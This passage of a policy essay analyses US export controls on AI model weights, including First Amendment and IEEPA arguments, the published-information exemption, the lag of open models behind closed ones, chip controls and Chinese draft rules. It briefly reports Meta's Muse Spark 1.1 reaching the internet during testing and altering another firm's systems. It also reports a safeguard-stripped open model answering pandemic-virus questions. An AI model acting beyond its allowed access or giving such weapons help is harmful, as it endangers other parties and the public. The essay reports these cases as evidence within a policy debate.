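The weights file itself seems to have a much weaker claim to First Amendment protection than a paper, the training code or a description of the architecture. Researchers learn from weights by running software on them, not by reading the numbers for the developer's ideas. A developer could still argue that releasing weights is how the field shares results, and a court that followed *Junger* might give that argument some credit before turning to the government's interest in security.

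In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should have First Amendment protections either way.

*Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, gives some idea of what such protections could involve. The Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, to go to court themselves if they wanted to block a film, and to prove their case there. Under the same rules for weights, BIS would have perhaps a few weeks to review a planned release and would then have to persuade a judge to block it. The Court has since held that permit systems that don't depend on content need clear standards but not all of these procedures. Even if weights are speech, a scheme based only on training compute might therefore need fewer of them. The June letter to Anthropic contained neither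 a standard nor a deadline.

### Informational materials and court review

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), on which most US sanctions rest, protects the flow of information more directly. Its Berman Amendment bars the President from using IEEPA to regulate the import or export of "informational materials", which include publications, films and recordings in any format. In 2020 federal judges relied on the amendment when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A developer could argue that a finished weights file is informational material too, though no court seems to have decided the point.

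The amendment limits only the powers that IEEPA grants. That once mattered for export controls, because the previous export statute lapsed in 2001 and presidents kept the EAR in force under IEEPA until 2018. ECRA then gave the regulations their own statutory basis, and Congress did not include the amendment in ECRA. Legion raised the informational-materials argument anyway, according to the Harvard Law Review essay, but that argument would work better against sanctions than against an order under ECRA. The argument could also matter for Chinese open models, since the government's main power to restrict foreign information technology comes from an executive order based on IEEPA.

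ECRA also makes BIS's decisions hard to challenge by exempting them from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which people normally sue federal agencies. BIS can therefore amend § 734.7 without first seeking public comment, and a developer cannot ask a court to strike down the amendment as arbitrary. In the gun-file dispute, the Ninth Circuit held in 2021 that this exemption barred the states from getting judicial review of the Commerce Department's rule.

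A challenger can still argue that BIS exceeded its statutory powers, but the error has to be glaring. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit, whose decisions bind the court where Legion sued, rejected such a claim from a Chinese textile company that BIS had put on a trade blacklist. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate last-minute throw in American football.

ECRA limits judicial review, but courts will normally still hear constitutional claims unless Congress has clearly said otherwise, so a developer whose release BIS had blocked would probably lead with the First Amendment. If the court accepted that weights are speech, ECRA's limits on review could count against the government, because in prior-restraint cases courts most distrust licensing systems that keep judges out.

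## Is open release an uncontrolled export? The arguments and the evidence

An American company needs a licence to email its unpublished weights to a Chinese laboratory on the US trade blacklist, and BIS would almost certainly refuse one. If the company posts the same file on a public website, the laboratory can download it without anyone violating the EAR. Critics call this a loophole. Defenders of the published-information exemption reply that closing it would hurt American developers and their users more than it would hurt the laboratory.

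### The rival who downloads the file

Export controls depend on distinguishing between permitted and prohibited recipients, which a developer can't do after publishing a model's weights. Licence terms are a poor substitute. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on Llama. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats such allegations as evidence that developers often can't enforce their terms.

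The exemption might also encourage companies to publish. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described open-sourcing as an "escape hatch" from the January 2025 controls on foreign-made weights. BIS never enforced those controls, so nobody found out how many companies would have published their models to avoid them. Probably few would have, since a company that sells access to a secret model loses most of its advantage by publishing it.

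Groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted BIS's controls to address open-source models from the start, according to Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025). Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that China's support for open weights exploits the fact that the US has no legal tools to regulate them once published. That is a little too strong, because BIS could amend the exemption, but no current US export rule would stop someone from downloading published weights.

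The usual reply is that a control on publication would do harm and could be evaded. Soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argued that developers would have to check their users' identities, which would destroy open access. Foreign buyers could still steal the file or get it through an intermediary, as they already do with chips.

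MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks enforcement is more practical than that. Users generally get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, or run them on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. US law applies to all of these. But MacCarthy is defending a ban on models that fail safety tests, which does some good if it keeps a dangerous model away from most people. An export control aimed at a foreign army fails if the army gets a single copy.

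### The release that nobody can recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with one it hosted in June 2026, or watch for misuse. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* quotes the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on the resulting "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse." Users can also remove a model's safeguards, in some cases within minutes, according to MacCarthy. A researcher at the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. That doesn't prove the answer would have worked, but the developer could no longer intervene.

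The first Just Security essay responds that the added risk of a release depends on what people can already get. Another open model adds little risk if comparable ones exist, but one that gave new help with biological weapons could add a great deal. The risk also depends on who downloads the model, since China's government may have powerful closed models of its own, while smaller groups rely more on open ones.

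This is a problem for using export controls in particular. The people who gain most from an open release may be small groups that are on no government list, and some may be Americans in the United States, whom an export control would not stop from downloading the file. The essay instead proposes that developers assess each model before release, with independent oversight. They would publish low-risk models and give the most dangerous ones only to vetted researchers. Özcan and colleagues propose a similar tiered system.

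The two sides also disagree about whether wide access helps attackers or defenders. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that many technology companies signed that July, compares open weights to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed with much of the letter but rejected its claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He worries that a capable model could help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence against the virus would take years. Anthropic sells closed models and Microsoft rents out servers that can run open ones, so neither is neutral. On biology, though, Amodei's argument seems better, because nobody can get a vaccine to millions of people overnight, as a software company can with a patch.

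### Would restrictions drive users to Chinese models?

A licensing system would also burden people who present no risk. The first Just Security essay counts at least 100,000 models built on Llama, many of which would not exist if Meta had needed to screen users. But it also casts doubt on whether open models do much to advance the frontier, noting that DeepSeek drew on a closed OpenAI model to build its own.

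The more common warning is that foreign users would turn to China. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that US rules penalising open weights would cede leadership in open models to other countries. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, more than American ones. Developers have made over 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. The essay concedes that downloads are not the same as products or revenue. It warns that governments, universities and start-ups that cannot afford to train a frontier model will build on whatever they can download, and that the country supplying those models will gain influence over standards and security.

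The June 2026 order against Anthropic gives some evidence of how customers and competitors react. Lawfare reports that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model any business could run on its own hardware. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, advertised a model "without the risk of export controls". In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, predicted that much of the world would now prefer Chinese open models, at least on the margin.

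Z.ai could not have trained GLM-5.2 overnight, so the order could have changed the timing and marketing of the release but not the model itself. The order also restricted closed models that customers had been paying for. Foreign customers who lose a service without warning have good reason to want model weights they can keep. That makes American open weights more attractive too, as long as the government does not restrict them.

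### How far behind are open models?

In January 2025, BIS justified exempting published weights partly on the grounds that the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones. The best open models are still behind, but now only by months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models with an index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open model, it finds the date when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, scored 337, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323.

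Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks the gap overall and in cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses the institute's own hacking tests. The table gives their results alongside Raschka's.

| Open models | Ability | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | Overall | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | Overall | 177 days | Raschka |
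| Most capable open models, January to May 2026 | Overall | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | AISI |

It is less clear that the gap is closing. AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity through most of 2025, so open models seem to have gained ground there. But Epoch AI estimated the overall lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. All these figures probably understate the closed laboratories' lead, because those laboratories may reach a given score privately before they release a model.

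Even a few months' lead can give software companies time to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before an open model can exploit them. But a model that trails the frontier can still do plenty of harm. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

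Raschka's figures also cast some doubt on how much the June order could have achieved. Less than five months later, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has a higher overall score on the index than Fable 5, one of the two models that Commerce restricted. But the government issued the order because it was worried about hacking, where open models trail by more, so Kimi K3.1 Pro may not match Fable 5 there.

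### What would a US rule on open weights achieve?

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open models are Chinese. If BIS required a licence to publish weights, it could keep the next version of Ergo from a buyer in Shanghai, but that buyer could download Kimi K3.1 Pro instead. By Raschka's dates, Ergo is about three months behind Kimi. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. For American open models at their current level, a restriction would mostly determine who can use the capability easily.

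A rule covering open weights would do more if an American laboratory planned to publish a model as good as Fable 5.2. Chinese developers would immediately get a model that might otherwise take them three months or longer to match, and they could study its weights and train them further. At present, though, the companies with the strongest models keep them closed for commercial reasons, so they have little wish to use the loophole, even though it exists in law.

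China's policy could change this calculation. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) describes a conflict between President Xi Jinping's support for open source and his calls for tighter security. In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on overseas access to their best models, including a ban on releasing them publicly. Cheung and Wang see a tiered system emerging, in which developers could publish basic models freely, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would have to stay in China.

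On 16 October the ministry published draft export controls. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 23 of the 40 additions concern AI. The draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. Companies could export technology in the "restricted" category if they followed the rules for it.

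China's draft export rules would exempt technology that is already public through an open-source release or a paper, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The exemption resembles the US one. The licensing provision suggests that a Chinese laboratory might need permission before it publishes a model containing restricted technology, whereas an American laboratory can probably make its weights exempt by uploading them. The draft would not control access through programming interfaces, the kind of access that Commerce tried to restrict in June.

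In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026), Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security reads the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open weights. If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing their best models, foreign buyers would have fewer substitutes, so a US control on open weights would be more useful. The warning about driving users to China would also be somewhat weaker. Neither government could recall the models already in circulation, so the change would take time to matter.

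### Controlling chips instead of files

If export controls work only at chokepoints, as Khawam argues, advanced chips are an obvious one. They are physical objects that few companies can make, and a developer needs thousands of them to train a frontier model. Amodei, who opposes a ban on open models, wants the US to stop selling powerful chips to China and to crack down on smuggling. If Chinese laboratories have less computing power, their models will be weaker whether or not they publish the weights.

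Under earlier chip controls, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could rent time on them in a data centre in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted against this in November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule also covers subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in one of those places. BIS will decide applications case by case.

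The rule still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Dubai buys chips for local customers and later starts renting a large amount of capacity to a Chinese laboratory, it will then need a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get one or face restrictions on future exports. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies. It also imposed a separate licence requirement on advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements.

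These controls can also limit what a country does with weights it has downloaded. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, so running it for thousands of users takes a lot of hardware. Small-scale misuse takes much less, and Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that can run on consumer chips match frontier performance within about a year.

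The second Just Security essay accepts that chip controls can buy time but argues that they can no longer determine who leads in AI. It points out that Chinese companies have kept releasing better models despite the controls. The three-month gap fits that view, though it doesn't show how large the gap would be without the controls. Amodei attributes part of China's progress to distillation and wants the government to deter distillation too. The new rule is too recent to have affected any of the figures in the table.

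Chip controls would not stop an American company from publishing its weights. They slow the growth of Chinese AI capability, including that of future Chinese open models, but do not change the exemption.

### US policy in 2026

The US government has so far largely left open models alone. In July some officials were considering restrictions on Chinese ones, which led to the industry letter and a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a start-up group. In August, Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that American open-weight models were exempt from the administration's new voluntary safety review. The White House had no plans to publish the review's framework.

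MacCarthy, who thinks the exclusion also covers Chinese models, calls the review voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses to cooperate may face export controls. Oddly, this puts pressure to submit to a review on developers of closed models, who can monitor their users and shut a model down, but not on developers of open models, who lose all control of a model once they release the weights.

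During security testing, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of a testing company's mistake and altered another firm's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to let Meta skip the same rigorous testing just because it has decided to give the model away.

One objection is that testing an open model is pointless when users can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can also get round a closed model's safeguards, by fine-tuning or distilling it. That answer is incomplete, because the developer of a closed model can cut off customers it catches doing this. Testing the open model with its safeguards removed would be better, because it would show what anyone could do with the weights. The test would have to come before release, while BIS can still require a licence for the weights.

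A US review could not stop Moonshot from publishing a model from Beijing. Amodei thinks that testing would have to be global to work, and that China might agree out of self-interest to limited cooperation against biological weapons. MacCarthy would give China another reason to cooperate by requiring safety testing of every model, open or closed, before it can enter the American market.
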